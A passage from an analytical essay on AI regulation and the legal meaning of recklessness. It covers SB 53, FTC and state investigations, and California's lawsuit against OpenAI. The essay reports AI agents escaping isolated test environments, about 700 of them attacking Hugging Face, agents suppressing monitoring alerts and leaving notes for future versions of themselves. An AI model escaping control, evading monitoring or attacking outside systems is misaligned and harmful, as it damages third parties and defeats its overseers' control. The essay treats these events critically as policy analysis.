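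Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, didn't think the framework was ambiguous. If a court agreed with him, OpenAI's good faith might not protect it. The good-faith exception in SB 53 covers statements, so it could excuse OpenAI for saying that it had complied, but the separate duty to comply with the framework has no such exception. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by rewriting the framework and publishing its reasons.

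California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public case about the model appears to have followed. Only the attorney general's office can sue OpenAI for the SB 53 penalty, so the Midas Project cannot do so itself. The dispute over what the framework meant therefore remains unresolved.

### Investigations after the Hugging Face attack

Officials responded much faster when OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In a letter dated 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states told Altman that OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They told the company to preserve 11 categories of material, including any internal complaints about safeguards and any notes agents had left for future versions of themselves. They also demanded that OpenAI stop testing its models'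 advanced hacking abilities until it could test them responsibly.

The demand to preserve documents may prove more useful than the demand to stop. If employees warned that the testing environment was insecure, their messages would show what the company knew when it reassured the public. Senator Josh Hawley opened his own inquiry into the attack in September. A congressional inquiry can publish evidence and question executives, but it can't fine a company.

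The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating the AI industry. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that the investigation covered possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers. Two weeks later the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* says the agency asked for records of safety incidents and some of the companies' marketing materials. Investigators could use these to check the companies' promises against what they knew at the time.

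On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. According to Infobae, Anthropic warned prospective investors that the investigation could be expensive and might force it to change the design of its models. As of early November, the FTC had not accused either company of breaking the law.

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said in September that records of the incidents showed AI systems carrying out instructions, not acting on their own. This description of agents that attacked targets nobody had chosen is disputed, but it could simplify enforcement because a company could not blame its model for what happened. The investigation also includes METR, which both companies had used to examine their incidents. METR has useful evidence, and its inclusion doesn't mean the FTC suspects it of anything. Still, other outside reviewers may become more reluctant to accept confidential information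 if doing so can lead to a federal investigation.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. He alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public" and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

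The lawsuit challenges both OpenAI's public statements about its testing and the testing itself. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta alleges OpenAI assured the public its tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. He also alleges that the testing was so unsafe that it was a public nuisance, a legal term for interference with rights that a community shares.

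Bonta also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Even if these figures are right, they don't prove deception, since a company has no general duty to publish every failed test, and some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial. Bonta's case would be strongest if OpenAI had implied that the 27 were a complete list, or had described its controls as reliable while it knew about the rest.

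OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit singled out one company for a problem every major developer had found. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Even if his first point is true, it may not be a defence, because a court will ask whether OpenAI's own assurances were misleading. Anthropic's disclosure of similar incidents would help OpenAI more against claims about its conduct, where OpenAI could argue that it had been as careful as anyone else in the industry.

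News reports of the complaint mention California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law is easier for the state to use because it prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice and doesn't require a catastrophic risk. SB 53's duty to report an incident would be difficult to apply to the attack. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls can also count, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. Bonta could argue that OpenAI was testing hacking, not deception, but he would still have to prove that the model deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and that this materially increased catastrophic risk.

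The penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of about 53 undisclosed incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be only $265,000 (53 × 2 × $2,500). If it instead counted a million misled users, each entity could owe $2.5 billion. Bonta is also asking the court to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged violations and to order it to change its practices. The order could matter most, because a judge might require specific safeguards before OpenAI runs similar tests again. SB 53 by itself does not require them.

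### The White House accord

The day before the FTC confirmed its investigation, the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls and outside auditors. House Speaker Mike Johnson called its commitments "voluntary". Asked whether the accord was binding, President Trump said it was "morally" binding, ABC News reported.

A company that ignores the accord therefore faces no penalty. However, a public promise can indirectly create a legal duty. If a signatory told customers that an independent auditor had approved its safety controls, and no auditor had, the FTC could treat this as ordinary deception. A vague commitment to "strong controls" would not expose the company in the same way. The accord's practical value depends on whether companies make promises specific enough for others to tell when they are broken.

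### Should the law require more than disclosure?

Anthropic has made the main case for disclosure rules. When it endorsed SB 53, it supported the "trust but verify" principle recommended by a group of experts that California's governor had convened, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The law would require companies to be open about their methods without dictating which technical methods they use. This flexibility makes sense because a law that had required Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability in 2025 might have forced companies to keep running them in 2026, after models had reached the top of the scale.

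Publication also gives critics specific rules to check a developer's conduct against. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, rather than just a promise, only because OpenAI had written the rule down and California's SB 53 had made it binding.

The main objection is that companies decide what they will be held to. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 basically requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. This can reward vagueness. Suppose one developer promises to delay any model that passes a named hacking test, and another promises to take "appropriate measures". If both release a model that passes the test, only the first has clearly broken the law, even though its policy was better.

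The ban on misleading statements may discourage openness too. A comment under the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that companies can reduce their legal risk by not talking about catastrophe at all. SB 53 limits this by requiring large developers to publish frameworks and summaries, but it doesn't require executives to answer questions candidly. Bonta's lawsuit adds to the worry because, the Associated Press reports, he cites OpenAI's own disclosure in October that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts. Prosecutors should be able to use such admissions, but they will get fewer of them if companies conclude that silence is safer. A judge could reduce this problem by lowering the penalty for companies that disclose promptly.

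OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but now says that disclosure isn't enough. In August 2026, it asked California to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen their cybersecurity. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the cost could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, but also thought the precautions might be necessary. His concern about competition would be less serious if California kept the $500 million revenue threshold. The request does address a real gap, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test, before any release that would have required a public report.

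Outside audits would be another way to go beyond disclosure. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, included them in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that he predicted they could return under the next governor. The governor did, however, sign a law in September 2026 requiring independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

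An audit law could let each developer choose its own methods and require an independent auditor to decide whether the resulting evidence supports the developer's conclusion. Such an auditor could have rejected Anthropic's survey of 16 employees without telling the company how to run a better one. Experts would sometimes disagree about how much evidence is enough, and few organisations are both qualified to judge and financially independent of the developers. Legislators would therefore also have to decide who pays the auditors and what happens to a release if an auditor rejects the developer's conclusion.

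## When is it fair to call an AI developer reckless?

In his September 2026 essay on slowing down, Amodei wrote of AI that "building it too fast is reckless". Critics use the same word about companies like his. Calling a company reckless is more serious than saying it made a mistake, because it implies that the company's leaders knew about a danger and went ahead without a good enough reason. Legal definitions of recklessness are useful even outside court because they specify what an accuser has to show.

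### Recklessness, negligence and justified risk

Standard American definitions of recklessness and criminal negligence come from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for state criminal laws written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges and lawyers. Under the code, a reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Disregarding the risk must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in that situation, given the purpose of the conduct and what the accused knew. A criminally negligent person creates the same kind of risk without noticing it, though they should have.

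The institute's Restatement of Torts, which covers civil claims for injury, defines recklessness differently. *The Wreckage of Recklessness* (Rapp, 2008) quotes section 2 from a 2005 draft of the third edition, which sets two conditions. The person must know of the risk, or know facts that would make it obvious to someone else in their position. The precaution they failed to take must also be so small a burden, compared with the risk, that the failure demonstrates indifference. Section 3, as quoted in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, defines ordinary negligence as a failure to take reasonable care. Whether care was reasonable depends mainly on the likelihood and severity of the harm and the burden of taking precautions.

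Suppose an engineer warns the head of an AI company that a test environment has a flaw, that agents could use it to attack outside systems, and that fixing it would take a day. If the head starts the test anyway to avoid the delay, she is reckless under both definitions. If she never opened the message and had no other reason to suspect a flaw, she may be negligent but isn't reckless. If she read a technical report that would have alarmed any competent person in her job but didn't recognize the danger, she could be reckless under the Restatement and only negligent under the Model Penal Code.

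Knowingly taking a large risk can also be justified. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes a reporter who worked on the *Model Penal Code*, who gives the example of a surgeon performing an operation that will very probably kill the patient, but reasonably thinking the patient has no safer chance. The reporter admitted that no formula can identify which risks are justified, so a jury has to weigh everything and decide whether to condemn the conduct.

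The comparison with a surgeon supports AI developers only up to a point. Humanity isn't already dying, as the surgeon's patient is. The patient also gets the benefit of the operation as well as the risk, and can usually refuse it, while most of the people whom advanced AI might kill have not been asked.

### What a public warning concedes

A leader who gives a high probability of catastrophe has admitted knowing about the risk. Amodei can't put the chance of things going very badly at 25% and later claim that the danger never occurred to him. Arthur Mensch of Mistral, who dismisses talk of extreme risk, could be at most negligent under the *Model Penal Code* if he believes what he says. This standard seems to favor leaders who have thought less about the danger.

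The Restatement reduces the advantage of denying the danger, because a leader who denies it may still know facts that would make it obvious to others. Avoiding the facts doesn't necessarily help either. A chief executive who suspects that a model is dangerous and cancels the test that would settle the question is already aware of a risk. Even if a leader is only negligent, which is a lesser charge than recklessness, negligence about humanity's survival would be a terrible failing.

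Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* argues that a developer's admission of danger is enough to justify alarm, whether or not the danger is real. Its author imagines a neighbour whose home chemistry experiment might help cure cancer but, by his own calculations, has a reasonable chance of levelling the apartment building. The author would call the police without checking the neighbour's figures, and thinks the public should react to AI companies the same way, despite doubting that AGI will kill everyone.

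Calling the police is clearly right. But if they find that Tom's chemicals are harmless, he was deluded, and there was no substantial risk for him to disregard. His confession is good evidence of what he believed and a good reason to investigate, but it can't replace the investigation.

### The charge in four premises

The charge against a developer can be set out as follows:

1. The company's conduct creates a substantial risk of catastrophe.
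2. Its leader knows this.
3. Precautions are available at a tolerable cost.
4. No sufficient reason justifies going ahead without them.

An accuser has to show that all four apply to the same conduct. Joining a race to build superintelligence, releasing a particular model and running a badly secured test are different acts, and a company could be reckless in one and careful in the others.

**Is the risk substantial?** The first edition of the Restatement required a high probability of substantial harm. By that standard, hardly anyone could call AI development reckless, since even Amodei thinks a good outcome is three times as likely as a very bad one. The *Model Penal Code* refers to the "nature and degree" of the risk, so severity counts too. A 1% chance of an aircraft crashing can therefore be a substantial risk even though a 1% chance of breaking a window is trivial.

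A better objection is that there may be no single risk to measure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk depends heavily on how developers train, test and safeguard their models, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If he's right, an accuser can't take his 25% for the whole technology and assign it to Anthropic. But this also makes each developer more responsible for the part of the risk it controls. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei mostly asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A company would have to make that argument in an adequate risk assessment.

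**Does the leader know?** A general estimate also doesn't show what a leader thinks about a particular decision. Amodei could believe both that the industry is heading for disaster and that Anthropic's next model adds almost nothing to the danger. Anthropic's own risk report would be the natural evidence of what he believes about that model. If the report concludes that the risk is low, and its evidence supports that, he hasn't knowingly created a substantial risk by releasing the model. A weak report is less of a defense, particularly if he knew it was weak.

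Rapp draws on behavioural economics and neuroscience to argue that people don't process risk the way the definition of recklessness assumes, and that many decisions are neither clearly conscious nor clearly unconscious. An executive might quote a probability of extinction in every interview without it influencing any of their decisions. But the law requires awareness, and someone can be aware of a danger without fearing it.

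**Are there precautions?** Waiting is a precaution against the risks of superintelligence, and it is available to a developer even if nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe. Amodei himself thinks that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. The disagreement is about the downsides of waiting. More ordinary dangers can be addressed with measures such as monitoring and guardrails. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both said they were pausing some evaluations while they added these, after their models broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026.

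Rapp points out a flaw in the Restatement's comparison of burden with risk. Someone could count as reckless for ignoring a tiny risk merely because the burden of avoiding it was very small, even though such conduct lacks the immorality people associate with recklessness. He therefore doubted that courts everywhere would accept this comparison. His objection is weaker when the possible harm is a catastrophe, because even a small chance of one is serious.

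The last premise, that no sufficient reason justifies going ahead, is where developers have their best answers.

### "Others will build it anyway"

When he resigned, Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic expect other developers to be irresponsible, and conclude that they have to build the technology themselves "despite the risk". If they are right, a company that holds back gives up its influence over the technology without making anyone safer.

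Suppose that one company's restraint would cut the chance of human extinction from 10% to 9.9%. With about 8 billion people alive, that would save 0.001 × 8 billion, or 8 million, lives in expectation, without counting future generations. If the restraint cost $100 billion, that would be $12,500 for each expected life saved. Governments routinely spend much more than this to prevent a death, so the cost would be small compared with the risk.

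But the calculation assumes that restraint lowers the risk. It might not.

| What happens when the company holds back | Chance of extinction | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| The whole race slows a little | Falls from 10% to 9.9% | 8 million |
| An equally careful rival takes its place | Stays at 10% | 0 |
| A less careful rival takes the lead | Rises from 10% to 10.1% | −8 million |

The company's leader won't know which of these will happen. If she gives the first a 50% chance, the second 30% and the third 20%, restraint lowers the risk by 0.03 percentage points on average (0.5 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1) and saves 2.4 million lives in expectation. If she thinks the first and third are equally likely, the expected number saved is zero. The number of people at stake multiplies the effect of restraint whether that effect is good or bad, so she can't use it to work out whether restraint helps.

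An accuser therefore has to argue that restraint would probably help. That argument is fairly good for the leading companies. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. If he is right, nobody could immediately replace either company. A company in fifth place can argue more plausibly that its withdrawal would change nothing, though it also has less reason to claim that the world needs it in the race.

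Every company can use this excuse. Each could be right that stopping alone wouldn't help, even though together they create a danger that they could avoid by agreement. A leader who uses it should therefore be trying to reach such an agreement. Coxon thought that the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American companies easier to reach, and a few days later Amodei and Sam Altman publicly supported a slower pace.

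A company can take some precautions without anyone else's cooperation. It can secure its tests, publish its results and protect its models from theft while continuing to compete. These measures may delay it by a few weeks, but a rival's recklessness doesn't justify skipping them.

### The benefits that delay would cost

Amodei has personal reasons to want AI to advance medicine quickly. In his September essay, he wrote that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later, and that he himself survived an early-stage cancer that would not have been treatable fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, even a short delay could lead to many deaths.

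The legal scholar Perry (2024) uses a bus to show why such losses matter. Slowing down would reduce the risk to pedestrians by an amount worth $500, at a direct cost of $50. But the passengers are medical staff on their way to a hospital, and their late arrival would cost patients $480, so the full cost of $530 exceeds the benefit. Perry notes that the loss to patients doesn't count under the traditional legal definition, so the driver would still be unreasonable not to slow down. A developer that defends itself by pointing to future cures may therefore have a stronger economic argument than legal one.

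Suppose the company's restraint in the invented example also delayed cures by a year, and that 5 million people died who would otherwise have been saved. Restraint would still save 3 million lives on balance. But if it lowered the risk of extinction by only 0.05 percentage points, it would save 4 million lives and lose 5 million, so the company would have a good reason to go ahead.

A developer can't easily justify its work by the cures AI would bring while also claiming that others will build the technology anyway. If an equally capable rival would take its place at once, the cures would arrive on time, so no patients would die because the developer held back, though holding back wouldn't save anyone from extinction either. The developer could say that its rivals would be slower or care less about medicine, but it would then be admitting that they can't fully replace it.

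A company can also usually delay more capable models without giving them up forever, and it could keep using its present models for medical research in the meantime. The deaths of people waiting for a cure are a real reason not to delay, but extinction would also end every later chance to cure anyone.

### Rivalry with China

Treasury secretary Scott Bessent thinks competition with China rules out a pause. Axios quoted him as saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". According to Business Today, President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". The serious worry behind these statements is that an authoritarian government with the most powerful AI could use it to dominate other countries, in which case American restraint might prevent one catastrophe but allow another.

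How much restraint this rules out depends on the size of the American lead. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slower pace to threaten that lead. If American companies were a year ahead, they could spend three months on safety and still be nine months ahead, but if they were two weeks ahead, the same delay would put them behind. Bessent's "nothing else matters" would justify any risk, whatever the size of the lead, even though an American system that escaped human control could harm Americans as badly as a Chinese one.

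Nobody has tested whether China would refuse to slow down if the United States offered to. The early signs are not encouraging. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Some people in China seem to distrust American proposals for much the same reason that Bessent distrusts the Chinese. This distrust makes an agreement harder to reach, but it doesn't show that one is impossible.

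Rivalry with China also doesn't explain why American companies race each other. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports his warning that people were using excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify moving faster. Developers can't claim that everyone around the president wants them to hurry, either, because David Sacks, one of his technology advisers, told companies to slow down on their own if their unreleased models were dangerous.

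### Grok 4

When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, despite its promise to share evaluation results, researchers at rival companies criticised it for neglecting safety. These critics had a competitive motive to find fault, but anyone could easily confirm that the system card was missing.

The premise about precautions is the easiest to support here, because publishing test results takes very little effort and xAI's competitors were already doing it. The usual excuses are also weak. A rival's progress might be a reason to release a model quickly, but it can't explain keeping safety tests secret.

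The other premises are harder to establish. Elon Musk's earlier warnings show that he knew AI in general might be dangerous, but not that he thought Grok 4 was. The model exceeded the hacking thresholds in an early draft of xAI's framework, but that doesn't mean it posed a substantial risk of catastrophe, especially if similar models were already available.

A missing system card could reflect either of two failures. xAI may have tested the model properly but withheld the results, which would break a promise and prevent outsiders from finding mistakes. Or it may have done little testing and released a model without knowing what it could do. It would be fair to call xAI reckless if its leaders suspected a serious danger and chose not to investigate, but "irresponsible" is easier to defend on the public evidence.

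### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

Coxon accused both of his former employers, but he described their states of mind differently. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while at Anthropic the stakes are "well-understood" but the company is locked in a race. If he is right, OpenAI's failing is closer to negligence and Anthropic's is closer to recklessness, which is the worse charge even though Anthropic takes the danger more seriously.

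Coxon's direct evidence about Anthropic is limited. He told Axios that he had been there for only four months and had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, Mint reported. He worried about what would happen as the pressure grew, because companies in a race "have to cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing their models. He left before any of his equity vested, which makes a financial motive for his warning less likely, but the warning still lacks a specific example.

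Coxon's main charge is that joining the race is reckless, however carefully Anthropic behaves. He argued that trying to solve alignment at this speed "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". This puts the burden of proof on the company, which seems right when the people at risk never agreed to the risk. But Coxon also doubted that the world was on track to prevent a global race, and Anthropic could cite the same doubt as a reason to stay in the race.

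Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but defended Anthropic, writing that it "is trying its best", although it was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence. His defence is relevant under the Restatement because a reckless person, by its definition, shows indifference to the risk. It is weaker under the *Model Penal Code*, because someone can work hard to reduce a danger and still knowingly take a remaining risk that is unjustifiable. A comment in the first edition of the Restatement also says that a reckless person may hope "or even expects that his conduct will prove harmless".

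Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". In November Amodei went further and proposed principles for legislation. Mowshowitz lists five, which include testing and auditing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. A company that asks for rules to slow itself down is probably not indifferent to the danger. But a company can ask for such rules without slowing down, and Amodei had already written that the industry "must slow the pace".

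By his own account, the industry was moving faster than it should, he knew this, and more time would help. His remaining defence is that Anthropic can't usefully slow down by itself. If he is right about that, the race is reckless, but Anthropic isn't necessarily. If one of the two leading developers could slow the race by holding back, there are good grounds to call Anthropic reckless too.

### The attack on Hugging Face

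The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is a better test of the word "reckless" than the AI race is, because it involved a particular decision and actual harm. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part after escaping an isolated test environment, according to Khaleej Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model.

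OpenAI therefore knew beforehand that it was giving hacking tasks to models that might be good at them. Five months earlier, it had rated GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cybersecurity risk under its own framework. It also evidently knew that the test needed to be isolated, but none of this proves that it knew the isolation might fail.

California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. Whether the company was reckless could depend on which it did. If managers had seen agents escape from earlier tests and kept the same controls to save time, they consciously disregarded the risk. If the signs were in logs that nobody read, the company was probably negligent, though it could still be reckless under the Restatement if the facts its managers did know made the danger obvious. If a competent team had checked the environment carefully and the agents did something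 nobody could reasonably have expected, the company may have been neither negligent nor reckless.

The state says OpenAI admitted to more than 80 incidents, but their dates matter more than their number. Ten serious escapes before July would be strong evidence that OpenAI had been warned, but later ones would not show what it knew when it started the test.

OpenAI had a legitimate purpose, since a company can't know how dangerous its models are if it never tests their hacking abilities. That justifies running such tests, but not in an environment that staff know is insecure. OpenAI also can't excuse the test by saying that others would have done it anyway, because no rival was going to attack Hugging Face if OpenAI postponed its test. Delaying one evaluation would have harmed patients and national security very little. Of the four premises, only the one about knowledge is seriously in doubt.

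OpenAI's pauses after the attack, its published reports and its promise to admit outside evaluators suggest that it was not indifferent, at least once the damage was public. They also show that stronger precautions were feasible. But precautions often look obvious only after an accident, so OpenAI's ability to add them in August doesn't prove that its managers knew in July that they were necessary.

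The attack changed what every developer knows. Coxon called it a warning shot, and Anthropic has had similar incidents. A developer that now tests agents' hacking skills without checking that they are isolated and watching for escapes can't plausibly say it was unaware of the danger. If its agents then attack an outside company, it will probably be fair to call the developer reckless, even if that wasn't fair to OpenAI in July.
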